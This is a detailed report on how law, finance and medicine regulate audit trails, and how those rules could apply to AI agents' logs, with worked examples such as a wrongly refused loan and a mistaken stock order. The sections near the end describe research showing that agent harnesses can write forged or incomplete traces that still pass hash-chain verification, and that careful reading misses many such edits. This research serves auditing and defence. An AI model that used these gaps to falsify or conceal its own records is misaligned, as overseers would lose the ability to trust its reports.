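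Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, can order a company to keep all data and documents needed to assess whether it complied. This could include old versions of records as well as logs. But the power covers only AI systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those built by the same company or group as the underlying general-purpose model and those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office can use it on a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. If a lender bought a scoring agent from the company that developed the agent's underlying model, the AI Office could order that company to keep its traces but could not use this power to make the lender keep its income table. A company also can't keep versions that no longer exist when it receives the order.

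### Two unfinished standards

Technical standards could settle much of what Article 12 leaves open. Companies don't have to follow them, but if a system conforms to a harmonised standard, one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that it meets the corresponding requirement. Two standards on logging are in preparation:

| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
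| Level | International | European |
| Scope | Logging in AI systems | Logging, transparency and human oversight |
| Role | Technical specification | Fits the technical work to the AI Act |
| Stage in June 2026 | Final draft | Enquiry, when national standards bodies comment and vote |

Adam Leon Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the division follows a 1991 cooperation agreement under which the international and European bodies avoid duplicating work. The international body develops the technical foundations. The European standard refers to them and adds an annex that maps its clauses to the Act's requirements, and the presumption of conformity depends on that annex. A company that followed only ISO/IEC 24970 might keep excellent logs without gaining the legal benefit of that presumption.

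According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

According to ISO's public description, its standard will set out common capabilities, requirements and an "information model" for logging events, for use alongside a company's risk management. That model could include fields for inputs and record versions, but the description mentions neither. If the final text makes them optional, a provider could follow the standard without recording either.

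### What a rejected applicant can ask

The logs are for providers, deployers and authorities. A person affected by a decision has a separate right under Article 86 to an explanation from the deployer. The right covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

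A lender might satisfy Article 86 by explaining that an agent scored the application and that low income was the main reason for refusal. The article does not expressly require the lender to give the income figure or its source. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. On that view, the lender would have to include the figure, because an applicant who hears only "low income" can't tell whether the lender had the wrong figure.

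Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) often does. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, expects the newer right to remain secondary to the older one. Article 15 of the GDPR lets people obtain the personal data a company holds about them. If the company makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means, they can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 86 may therefore matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision with the help of an agent's score.

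*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), which the Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025, concerned a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated assessment found her credit inadequate. The court ruled that the GDPR entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her credit profile. The explanation had to let her understand which of her personal data had gone into the decision, and a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it has to give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

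The ruling therefore covers the specific personal data about the applicant that was used, but not the lender's internal policy page, which an agent might also have read in an outdated version.

The court also suggested that telling a person how far different data would have changed the result could be a sufficient explanation. This is close to the replay test, so a lender would need the original input and a working copy of the agent to give such an explanation honestly.

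### A refused loan and an unwanted order

Suppose a credit agency correctly reports that an applicant earns €3,000 a month. At 09:10 a faulty program at the lender writes this into the field for annual income. At 09:14 an agent refuses her loan, and at 09:30 a correction writes €36,000. She asks for an explanation a month later. If the high-risk rules already applied, the audit questions would have these answers:

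| Audit question | What the law provides | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent read? | She can learn which of her personal data the lender used, and Article 12 probably requires the log to show the inputs | Records that aren't about her |
| Which version? | No explicit rule | The €3,000, if the log contains only a pointer |
| Where did it come from? | The GDPR entitles her to available information on the source of data she did not supply herself | The program that put the figure in the wrong field |
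| Did it change the decision? | The lender may have to explain how her data affected the result | A test with the correct income |

The lender would name the credit agency as its source, and she might spend weeks disputing the agency's file, even though the file contains no error and the agency reported the right figure. The data the lender discloses could mislead her too, because the right of access normally covers what a company holds when it receives the request, and by then the lender's table shows €36,000. If nobody saved the earlier value, the lender could tell her in good faith that it refused her loan because her income of €36,000 was too low. That would not satisfy the court's requirement to explain what the lender actually did, but neither the ruling nor the GDPR sets a period for keeping the overwritten figure.

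The order for 1,188 parts involves no high-risk use and no personal data, so the purchasing company could delete the agent's trace the next day without breaching the AI Act or the GDPR. Bookkeeping rules would probably still require it to keep a record of the order.

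## What do older record-keeping rules require that the AI Act does not?

The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems, but it has no general rule about what happens to a record's old contents when someone corrects it. Some older rules for US brokers and medicine makers cover this, but they protect only certain records, which don't include much of what an agent reads.

### Brokers must be able to re-create the original

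Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs how broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves, preserve their records. Since 1997, paragraph (f) has required them to store electronic records in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, known as "write once, read many" (WORM). The rule was designed for optical disks, but the SEC later accepted software that prevents changes.

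According to the SEC's (2022) release amending the rule, many brokers ran their business on live systems that changed with every trade, and copied static snapshots into WORM storage only to comply. Even the regulator's staff usually asked for data from the live systems, because it was easier to search. They turned to the WORM copy when they suspected that someone had altered a record.

Since May 2023 a broker has been able to use an audit trail instead. According to the text in FINRA's *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations* (2025), published by the industry body that supervises US brokers, the trail must include:

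- every modification or deletion of the record or any part of it;
- the date and time of each action that created, modified or deleted it;
- the identity of the individual who did so, if applicable;
- anything else needed to keep the record authentic and to re-create the original.

If the stock count in the warehouse case had been such a record, the earlier value of 12 would have had to remain recoverable after the 09:30 correction, along with the times of both writes.

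Several trade associations asked the SEC for a looser standard of "appropriate systems and controls", like the one the US futures regulator had adopted. The SEC refused because it wanted a specific, testable outcome. For example, an examiner can change a record on a test system and ask for the original back. Article 12 of the AI Act is closer to the standard the SEC rejected, since it requires traceability "appropriate" to a system's purpose.

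The rule requires less for changes made by software. The draft required the trail to identify the individual behind each change, but a commenter pointed out that automated processes often make the changes. The final version therefore requires the time of every action, but an identity only where there is an individual to identify. If a copying job or an AI agent overwrites a record, the trail must show when this happened, but the rule doesn't expressly require it to show which program was responsible. A firm might still need that information to prove that the record is reliable.

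A broker's system must also check automatically that it stores records completely and accurately. The check doesn't test whether the records are true, so a wrong figure would pass if the system stored it unchanged.

### Which of an agent's inputs a broker has to keep

The audit trail requirement covers only records that brokers already have to keep, and only in their final form. The SEC gives the example of the blotter, a daily list of a firm's purchases, sales, receipts and payments. The firm's system may update the underlying data all day, but the broker needs an audit trail only for the daily record. The draft had required firms to be able to re-create "interim iterations" of a record. One industry group objected that this might not always be possible for a record that had changed many times, and the SEC deleted the phrase to make the scope clear.

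Imagine that a broker's trading agent is supposed to hold 1,200 shares of a company. At 09:10 a faulty program changes the holding on the live system to 12, at 09:14 the agent buys 1,188 more, and at 09:30 a correction restores the 1,200. The broker records the purchase in its blotter, which it must preserve for six years. But the false holding never reached a daily record, so the broker probably would not have to keep it.

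Rule 17a-4 has no general category for data that a program used in a decision. It covers some inputs for other reasons:

| What the agent read | Does Rule 17a-4 cover it? | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| An email or internal memo about the business | Yes, as a communication | 3 years |
| A client's account information | Yes, as a required account record | 6 years |
| Documents used for certain judgements about "special entities" | Yes, because the firm used them | 3 years |
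| An intraday holding | Probably not | None |
| A price from a live data feed | Not expressly | None |

The provision in the third row comes closest to requiring firms to keep the inputs to a decision. It covers dealings in swaps by special entities, which are clients such as cities and pension funds. A broker has to keep copies of the documents it used to judge, for example, such a client's finances or investment aims. The provision is narrow, but it shows that a regulator can write a rule about inputs without listing every database a firm might consult.

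The rules cover an agent that gives investment advice better than one that trades, because the advising agent relies heavily on client information. If a program enters a client's monthly income as annual income and someone later corrects it, the correction changes a record that the broker has to keep, so a broker that uses an audit trail would have to be able to recover the wrong figure. With WORM storage, whether the figure can be recovered could depend on when the firm makes its copy. A snapshot taken every evening would miss an error that lasted from 09:10 to 09:30, so WORM storage could preserve less than an audit trail, even though it sounds stricter.

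One provision allows something like a replay instead of a stored record. Brokers produce reports to look for unusual activity in customer accounts and must keep them for 18 months. According to FINRA's text, they may instead regenerate a report from historical data on request. If the software has changed and can no longer produce the same format, the broker can use the current version but must explain each change that affected the report. A broker that can't reproduce the report at all must hand over the parameters it used at the time.

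An ordinary report follows fixed rules, so the old data and parameters are usually enough to rebuild it. Rerunning an AI agent's decision may not reproduce it, so a regulator that extended this option to agents would have to decide how closely a rerun must match the original.

The SEC's rules on outside storage are also stricter than the AI Act's about who must have access to records. When a cloud company holds a broker's records, it normally has to promise in writing to let the regulator examine them and to supply copies. It can make a lighter promise only if the broker can reach the records independently, without asking the provider to transfer or decrypt them. If an agent's trace contained required records, a broker could not just leave it on the agent provider's servers and request a copy when someone complained.

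None of these provisions requires a log of reads. A broker with a flawless audit trail could show every value a client's income field had ever held, but not that an agent had read the field.

### Medicines: a correction may not hide the earlier entry

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar rule for electronic records that its regulations require, such as the manufacturing records of a medicine. Title 21, Part 11, Section 11.10(e) of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires secure, computer-generated and time-stamped audit trails of actions that create, modify or delete a record. Changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information".

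Suppose a sensor program writes a vaccine's storage temperature as 41, in degrees Fahrenheit, into a field for Celsius. An agent that manages the warehouse reads 41 and rejects the batch. Twenty minutes later, a technician corrects the field to 5. If the temperature is part of a required record, the original 41 has to remain available after the correction, so an auditor who arrives a month later can explain why the agent rejected good vaccine.

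According to the full text on FindLaw, a company has to keep the audit trail at least as long as it has to keep the record the trail belongs to. The section doesn't set a number of years. As long as the company has to keep the temperature, it also has to keep the history of the temperature field.

A related rule for laboratories expressly requires a reason for each change to automated data, which neither section 11.10(e) nor the SEC's audit trail rule does. FDAnews' *Audit Trails Remain Critical Defense During FDA Inspection* quotes the rule, section 58.130, which also requires a date and the name of the person responsible. In the vaccine case, the reason might be "Fahrenheit entered as Celsius", which would lead the auditor directly to the sensor program.

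Section 11.10(e) also has dated wording. It refers to the date and time of "operator entries and actions", which could be read as covering only what a human operator does. The SEC's 2021 draft had almost identical wording, but the SEC removed "operator entries" so that the rule would plainly cover automated actions too. The FDA's wording can also be read to cover them, since a program's write is an action that modifies a record, so a company that lets agents edit such records would be unwise to assume that the rule covers only human actions.

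Compliance is uneven even for human edits. Buta, writing on the blog of the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, calls the section one of the most under-implemented requirements in regulated computer systems, although it has been in force since 1997. He says many teams log who changed what and when, and assume that this is enough. He gives no figures, so this is a practitioner's judgement.

### Banks must know where their risk figures come from

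The rules so far preserve old versions but don't require anyone to trace a value to its source. Banking supervisors do ask for that. In 2013 the Basel Committee, an international body of banking supervisors, published principles on how banks should collect and report data about risk, usually called BCBS 239 after the document's number. The financial crisis of 2008 had exposed how badly some banks handled such data. A bank that can't add up what a group of clients owes it across all its branches can't tell how much it would lose if that group failed.

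The *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024) sets out how the European Central Bank expects the large banks it supervises directly to apply the principles. These banks should have "complete and up-to-date data lineages" for their main risk indicators and the critical data behind them. The lineage has to start where the data first enters the bank's systems and include every later extraction and transformation. One stated purpose is to trace the source of a data error quickly, which closely matches the wording of the third audit question.

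Lineage must be detailed to the level of the "data attribute", which the ECB compares to a column in a table. A bank with such lineage could discover that a program copies counts of boxes into a column meant for counts of pieces. Column-level lineage would not show which run of the program wrote the 12.

Keeping lineage "up-to-date" also has a drawback for an auditor. The guide does not expressly require the bank to keep older versions of its lineage, so after the bank repairs a faulty program, the graph may show only the repaired version.

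The guide covers two things that lineage software often misses. Under the guide, banks should apply the same data-quality policies to spreadsheets and other tools built by their own employees. They should also document manual workarounds, with an audit trail of changes and overrides. A clerk's correction at 09:30 would produce no lineage event in most systems, but the bank should document it if it affected a figure within the guide's scope.

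That scope covers only risk, financial and supervisory reports, important risk models and the main indicators in them. The bank's agent that approved a $2.4 million letter of credit probably read some data that also feeds these reports, such as how much the client already owes, and some that doesn't, such as an internal policy page. The ECB describes the guide, which is not legislation, as an account of how it applies existing law and says it adds no new requirements. However, a bank that persistently falls short can face fines, higher capital requirements or, in severe cases, the removal of board members.

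### Thirteen years of slow compliance

Banks have had a long time to comply and plenty of money to do it with, so their record is a useful guide to how hard lineage is:

| Review | Banks | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| ECB review begun in 2016 | 25 | None fully followed the principles |
| Basel Committee update, 2023 | 31 of the world's most important banks | 2 fully complied |
| ECB annual review, 2025 | 105 | Progress "slow and insufficient" |

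The second row comes from GARP (2026), a professional association for risk managers. GARP also reproduces a calculation by the accounting firm PwC, which scored the same 31 banks from 1 (non-compliant) to 4 (fully compliant). Their average score rose by 0.03 points between 2019 and 2022. At that pace, a bank one point short of full compliance would need about a century to reach it, though the pace is unlikely to stay constant.

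The ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025), its yearly assessment of the banks it supervises, found continuing trouble with data architecture, IT systems and quality checks. Of the new measures the ECB imposed to improve banks' governance and risk management, 20% concerned risk data. This figure is a share of measures, and one measure can count under several headings, so it doesn't show how many banks have a problem.

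These results cover all the principles together, so a bank can fail because its reports are late. Many were late in the review begun in 2016, when monthly risk reports often took 40 working days or more to produce. But lineage is evidently part of the difficulty. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) reports that banks still find lineage challenging because of old systems, data spread over many places, and the effort of keeping lineage current as data flows change.

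All of this concerns column-level lineage for a chosen set of figures. Tracing an agent's decisions is a larger task, because the agent can read any record its tools can reach and an auditor wants the exact version it read. If large banks struggle with the smaller task under direct supervision, other companies are unlikely to manage the larger one merely because an AI law requires "traceability".

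### Trading records and accurate clocks

EU law on financial markets is stricter about the order of events. Under MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment services, a firm that uses high-frequency trading algorithms must keep accurate, time-sequenced records of its orders, including cancellations, executed orders and quotes. A companion regulation requires investment firms to keep data on their orders and transactions for five years. When firms report a trade, they must also identify the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision, which is more than Rule 17a-4 expressly requires when a program changes a record. These records cover the orders but not the prices or news that led an algorithm to place them.

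The recorded order of events is reliable only if the clocks that timestamped them are accurate enough. The technical standard that took effect with MiFID II in January 2018 allowed the clocks of high-frequency traders to differ from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) by at most 100 microseconds. The limit was one millisecond for most other electronic trading and one second for trading by voice.

Two clocks can be wrong in opposite directions, so they can disagree by twice the error allowed for each. With a limit of 100 microseconds, they can disagree by 200. If one machine records a price change 300 microseconds after 09:14 and another records an agent's read at 450 microseconds, the agent might still have read the old price, because the two times are only 150 microseconds apart. With a limit of one millisecond, an auditor can't be sure of the order of events that two machines record less than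 two milliseconds apart.

Precise timestamps matter even for an agent built on a language model, which may take several seconds to decide. It reads the price quickly, and the price of a heavily traded share can change many times in one second. To know which price the agent received, the auditor needs an accurate time for the read or, better, a record of the price itself.

Within one database, a version number is still more reliable than any clock. Accurate clocks are most useful between organisations, because an exchange and a broker have no common version number for an auditor to compare.

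### What financial regulators advise on agents

In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA warned that complicated, multi-step reasoning can make an AI agent's results hard to trace or explain, and suggested that firms consider how to track what their agents do and decide. For generative AI in general, it mentioned storing prompt and output logs and recording which model version a firm used and when.

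The suggestion about prompts could help an auditor more than Rule 17a-4 does. The false holding of 12 shares never reached the blotter, but it would appear in a log of everything the model received, including tool results. It would be missing from a log of only the user's instructions. The report creates no new legal duty, so a broker may choose the narrower log.

Banking supervisors have so far focused on data. In a newsletter, the Basel Committee notes that AI's dependence on high-quality data makes sound data management more important, but it expressly gives no new guidance. The Committee treats AI mainly as a tool that could improve banks' risk data, and finds that this use is still at an early stage.

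### The log can outlive the data

If an agent's log contains only a pointer to data in another system, that data can expire long before the log does. The table puts the legal periods next to the history windows of common data stores:

| Length of time | Data store's history window | Legal minimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | PostgreSQL without triggers or an extension | |
| 1 hour | Spanner, default | |
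| 1 day | Snowflake, default | |
| 7 days | BigQuery; Spanner, longest | |
| 90 days | Snowflake, longest | |
| 6 months | | Logs of high-risk systems under the AI Act |
| 18 months | | US brokers' reports on unusual account activity |
| 3 years | | US brokers' business communications |
| 5 years | | Orders and transactions under EU trading rules |
| 6 years | | US brokers' daily record of trades |

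All the fixed retention windows are shorter than the shortest legal retention period, so only stores without a fixed limit, such as SQL Server and MariaDB history tables, can keep old versions for as long as the law requires logs to be kept.

Even the AI Act's six months is much longer than a pointer to overwritten data may last. If someone overwrites a figure soon after the agent reads it, a pointer to the original figure works for about 4% of the six months in BigQuery, and for about half with Snowflake's longest setting. A broker that keeps an order for six years with a pointer to such a figure in BigQuery could follow the pointer only for the first week.

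A company in this position may have complied with every rule that applies to it, because often no rule covers the table that the log refers to. The FDA's approach avoids this problem for the records it protects, because companies must keep a record's history for as long as they keep the record. A similar rule for agents would require a company to keep the versions of the records that a decision's log points to for as long as it must keep the log, or to store copies of their values in the log itself.

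## Can the history be stored, trusted and still allow deletion?

If a company copies what an agent read into its log, the evidence lasts as long as the log does. Storing the copies is cheap. Proving that nobody has altered them is harder, and deleting one person's data from a log designed never to change is harder still.

### What full copies would cost

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 decisions a day and the company keeps the logs for 183 days, roughly the AI Act's six-month minimum. Suppose also that the model receives 200 KB of context for each decision, and each decision draws on 50 records.

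| What the company keeps | Per day | Over 183 days |
|---|---|---|
| The full context | 2 GB | 366 GB |
| A 512-byte log entry for each record | 256 MB | 47 GB |
| A 32-byte hash of each record | 16 MB | 2.9 GB |

Cloud storage typically costs on the order of two cents per gigabyte per month. At that price, the 366 GB would cost about $7 a month, and six years of full contexts, about 4.4 TB, would cost under $100. Monitoring products that make every trace searchable can cost far more per gigabyte, so a company might keep recent traces in them and move older ones to plain storage.

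The figure of 512 bytes per log entry comes from *Agent Flight Recorder*, a logging system described below, and *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same figure in an illustration. At that size, a run with a thousand recorded data transfers produces about half a megabyte of entries, and a million such runs a day produce about half a terabyte. These totals exclude the stored content that the entries refer to.

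The estimate of 2 GB could be much too low. An agent may call its model 20 times in one run, and each call usually repeats everything the model has already received. Saving every input in full would store the same instructions and tool results over and over. The company can avoid this by storing each piece of text once, under its hash, and logging the list of hashes for each input. An auditor can still use the list and the stored text to rebuild exactly what the model received.

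Keeping only the hashes would take less than 1% of the space of the full contexts. A hash can confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but it can't restore a lost one.

### How hashes reveal a changed entry

Someone could still tamper with a stored log. For example, the team that owns the faulty copying job could change the 12 in the purchasing agent's trace to 1,200, and the agent would appear to have ordered 1,188 parts for no reason.

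A hash chain makes such changes detectable. The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's contents and the hash of the entry before it. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stock lookup returned 12 | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent ordered 1,188 | 7c1e | b05a |
| 3 | Supplier confirmed the order | b05a | 2f93 |

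If someone changes the 12 to 1,200, the hash of entry 1 becomes, say, 91d4. Entry 2 still contains the old hash, 7c1e, so the two no longer match. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate the hashes of entries 2 and 3, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The chain is then consistent again, but all three hashes are different, and the last might be 6ee0 instead of 2f93. An auditor can detect the forgery only if somebody kept a copy of an original hash, such as 2f93, where the forger couldn't change it.

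A Merkle tree combines many entries into one hash in a way that lets an auditor check a single entry without seeing the others. With the same three entries:

1. The software hashes each entry, giving A, B and C.
2. It hashes A and B together to get AB. C has no partner, so some systems pair it with itself to get CC.
3. It hashes AB and CC together to get the root.

To prove that entry 2 belongs to the log, the company gives the auditor entry 2, A and CC. The auditor calculates B from the entry, then AB, then the root, and compares the result with a root saved earlier. Entries 1 and 3 stay private. Doubling the number of entries adds only about one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier research in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of only 3 KB.

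### Tamper-evident databases and agent traces

Microsoft sells this protection as part of SQL Server. Microsoft's *Ledger overview* describes tables that keep every overwritten row, as temporal tables do, and also hash each change. The database combines the rows changed by each transaction in a Merkle tree, groups the transactions into a block, and chains each block to the previous one. The hash of the latest block, called a digest, represents the state of all the ledger tables when that block was created.

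An administrator who controls the machine can still edit the database files directly. The ledger can't prevent this, but a later verification will fail if the data no longer matches the saved digests. The digests must therefore be stored where the administrator can't change them. According to Microsoft's *Ledger digest management*, the database can upload one every 30 seconds to storage that blocks alterations, and skips the upload if nothing has changed.

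In the stock case, a ledger table would preserve both the 12 and the corrected 1,200, and an auditor could prove that nobody had edited either since. But somebody has to run the verification, and Microsoft reports that many customers who create ledger tables skip it.

Agent traces seldom have even this protection, as the survey by Wang and colleagues found. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, present a prototype that records each action together with the checks and approvals behind it, its effects, and hashes of the sources the agent retrieved. It chains the entries, groups them into Merkle trees of 100, and publishes each group's root on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. They tested each layer by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions:

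| Type of tampering | Hash chain alone | With Merkle trees | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing or deleting an entry | 9 of 10 detected | All detected | All detected |
| Changing the order of entries | All detected | All detected | All detected |
| Showing two people different versions of the log | None detected | None detected | All detected |

The chain alone missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash.

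Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for ordinary logging, and each entry grew from 272 bytes to 512. Closing a group of 100 events took about 30 milliseconds, but a live system could do this in the background. These delays are negligible beside a model call that takes seconds. The workloads were mostly synthetic, with only 38 events from real agent runs.

At the assumed fees, publishing the roots would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-fee network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. The illustrative company, with 500,000 log entries a day, would pay about $11.50 a day on the low-fee network, more than it pays in a month to store the full contexts. Publishing less often would reduce this cost but give a forger longer to change recent entries. Most companies could probably do without a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash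 chain on write-once storage enough for internal audits, and suggest that a trusted timestamping service may be cheaper for two organisations that can agree on one.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) seals a whole agent run at once with a signature, a trusted timestamp and a Merkle log. It rejected all three kinds of tampering in its tests. Its main server could accept only about 62 requests per second, however many machines sent them, but that is still about five million decisions a day at one request per decision. The slowest 1% of requests took nearly 27 seconds or more.

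A sealed run may also be hard to use. *NovaFabric* recorded every expected model call and every expected call through MCP, the tool standard, but only about 65% of the kinds of evidence the test scenarios were supposed to produce. When it replayed ten runs that used tools from the saved model responses, only two finished, because it didn't yet supply the saved tool results. An auditor in the stock case could have proof that nobody had altered the trace and still be unable to rerun the decision.

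### A valid seal on a false record

Hashes protect an entry only after the software writes it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by adding a hash chain to the harness of the coding agent aider and then making the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

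Records can also have unintended gaps. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent refuses the reply and records neither the reply nor the refusal. In one set of 28 runs, refusals for this or one other reason left gaps in the records of 19, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. When Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records, a Claude model detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the untouched records. Human readers, deciding by majority vote, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

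Dai and colleagues got much better results by keeping a second record, outside the harness, of everything that passed between it and the model. In one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, comparing the two records revealed 64 of 66 alterations and produced no false alarms among the 84 unaltered records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

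Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, extends this point to an agent's actions. Suppose a firm claims that a person approves every email with an attachment before its agent sends it outside the firm. One email that provably went out without approval disproves the claim. To confirm the claim, the auditor needs to know that no email is missing from the record. The agent's own log can't establish that, but the mail server's delivery log can if every outgoing email has to pass through the server.

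For the purchasing agent, the supplier's order book could serve as the second record. If the supplier received an order that isn't in the agent's trace, the trace is incomplete. The agent's reads are harder to check because the supplier never sees them, so the database would have to keep its own log of what it returned and to whom. If the same administrator controls both the database and the agent, that log is much weaker evidence.

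Signatures have a similar limit. They show who held the signing key, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that the key holder can sign a false record that no later check will catch. None of these methods would have exposed the faulty stock count, because the copying job did write 12 at 09:10.

### The Post Office had the data and often didn't look

The British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches from 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally demanded the money from the subpostmaster who ran it. Many paid from their own savings. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions. People made all of these decisions, relying on Horizon's accounts, and no AI was involved.

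A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. Mr Justice Fraser had to decide whether the Horizon system was reliable in the High Court's "Horizon Issues" judgment, *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019). The court found numerous issues with Horizon and ruled in favour of the subpostmasters, according to *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* by the claimants' barristers, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020).

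Bugs in Horizon could create shortfalls in a branch's accounts, and the judge found that they had done so many times. Horizon could therefore record a subpostmaster as owing money that had never been missing.

The court also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete branch data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied for years that this was possible. Some of the inserted transactions looked as if they came from the branch, so a Fujitsu engineer's entry could be attributed to the subpostmaster, which can be worse than having no name attached to it.

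Fujitsu kept a separate archive of the transactions in each branch. The Post Office could request extracts, but subpostmasters could not retrieve them themselves. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, it noted in many of the cases that there was no sign the Post Office had obtained this audit data for the prosecution. The court considered the failures of investigation and disclosure so serious that it called the prosecutions an affront to its conscience.

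Sir Wyn Williams, the public inquiry's chair, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. The volume deals mainly with the human impact and compensation. He found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate.

A hash chain would have made some later changes to the archive detectable, but it would not have flagged a shortfall caused by a bug or made the Post Office request the data. A company that uses agents could face the same conflict of interest, because it holds the traces and may benefit if a customer or supplier takes the blame. A sensible rule would give the accused person access to the relevant history before anyone demands money, and require the company to save that history as soon as the person disputes the claim.

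### When a person asks for erasure

The longer a company keeps such histories, the more likely it is to conflict with data protection law. Under the GDPR's storage-limitation principle (Article 5), a company may keep data in a form that identifies people for no longer than its purposes require. Under Article 17, a person can also demand erasure in some situations, such as when the company no longer needs the data or when the person withdraws the consent the company relied on.

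Consider again the applicant whose loan an agent refused because a program had recorded her monthly income of €3,000 as her annual income. She asks the lender to erase her data. Article 17 has several exceptions, and two matter most here:

- **Legal duties.** The lender can keep data that EU or national law requires it to keep. Once the AI Act's logging rules apply, this should cover the agent's log for at least six months.
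- **Legal claims.** The lender can keep data that it needs to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. She might sue over the refusal, so this could cover the false income figure until her time to sue runs out.

Both exceptions apply only as far as necessary. The lender would have a good case for keeping the figure and the agent's decision, but a much weaker one for keeping her entire file, or every applicant's data forever in case somebody sues.

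She may need the false figure more than the lender does, since it is her best evidence. Article 18 lets her require the lender to keep data it no longer needs if she needs that data for a legal claim. This helps only if she acts before the lender deletes the figure, and she may not know it exists.

A ledger database can make erasure very difficult. According to Microsoft's *Ledger considerations and limitations*, customers can't delete old rows from a ledger table's history. Dropping the table only renames and hides it, so the data remains. A lender that put applicants' incomes in such a table could correct the €3,000 but couldn't remove the original figure from the history.

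Some ledgers do allow removal. *LedgerDB* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that Alibaba's finance affiliate developed and uses. One command deletes the oldest part of the ledger. Another hides a single entry's contents but keeps its hash, so the rest of the ledger still passes verification. To limit abuse, hiding an entry requires signatures from both an administrator and someone in a regulator's role. In its developers' tests, the system wrote entries of up to about 4 KB in under a millisecond, so supporting deletion need not make a ledger slow.

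### Deleting the key instead of the record

Another compromise is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key before adding it to the log. When the data must be deleted, the company destroys the key. The encrypted text stays in the log, so every hash still matches, but nobody can read it.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considered this method and two alternatives in July 2026. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) assess them as follows:

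| What stays in the log | What the company deletes | The EDPB's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted data | The key | Unreadable unless someone breaks the encryption or the key has leaked |
| A hash made with a secret key or a random "salt" | The data and the key or salt | Should no longer be linkable to the data, under similar conditions |
| A cryptographic commitment | The data and the secret that opens the commitment | Nobody can recover or recognise the data, if the method is "perfectly hiding" |

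The salt is a long random number that the software mixes with the income before hashing. Without it, anyone could find the income by hashing every plausible value until one matched. A commitment also fixes a value without revealing it. A perfectly hiding commitment is equally consistent with every possible income, so even unlimited computing power could not reveal which one was recorded.

The EDPB considers key deletion an incomplete answer, because encrypted personal data is still personal data and encryption that is strong today may not be in 30 years. The EDPB advises against putting personal data on a blockchain, whether readable, encrypted or hashed, and prefers that companies store it elsewhere, where they can delete it. It also rejects the defence that deletion is technically impossible, because the company chose the technology.

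These guidelines are about blockchains, and parts of them don't apply to a chain that one organisation runs for itself, although the EDPB says its safeguards could still be useful there. A company's internal log carries less risk than a public blockchain, because the company can eventually delete the whole log and others don't hold copies. Destroying keys looks like a reasonable compromise for such a log, provided the company sets a date for deleting the log itself.

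The law firm Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* says the guidelines are unclear about when encryption or hashing makes data truly anonymous, and about corrections. The EDPB accepts that a later entry can sometimes correct an earlier one, but says that in other cases the company must erase the false data. For the loan applicant, this could decide whether the €3,000 stays in the history with a note that it was wrong or is erased.

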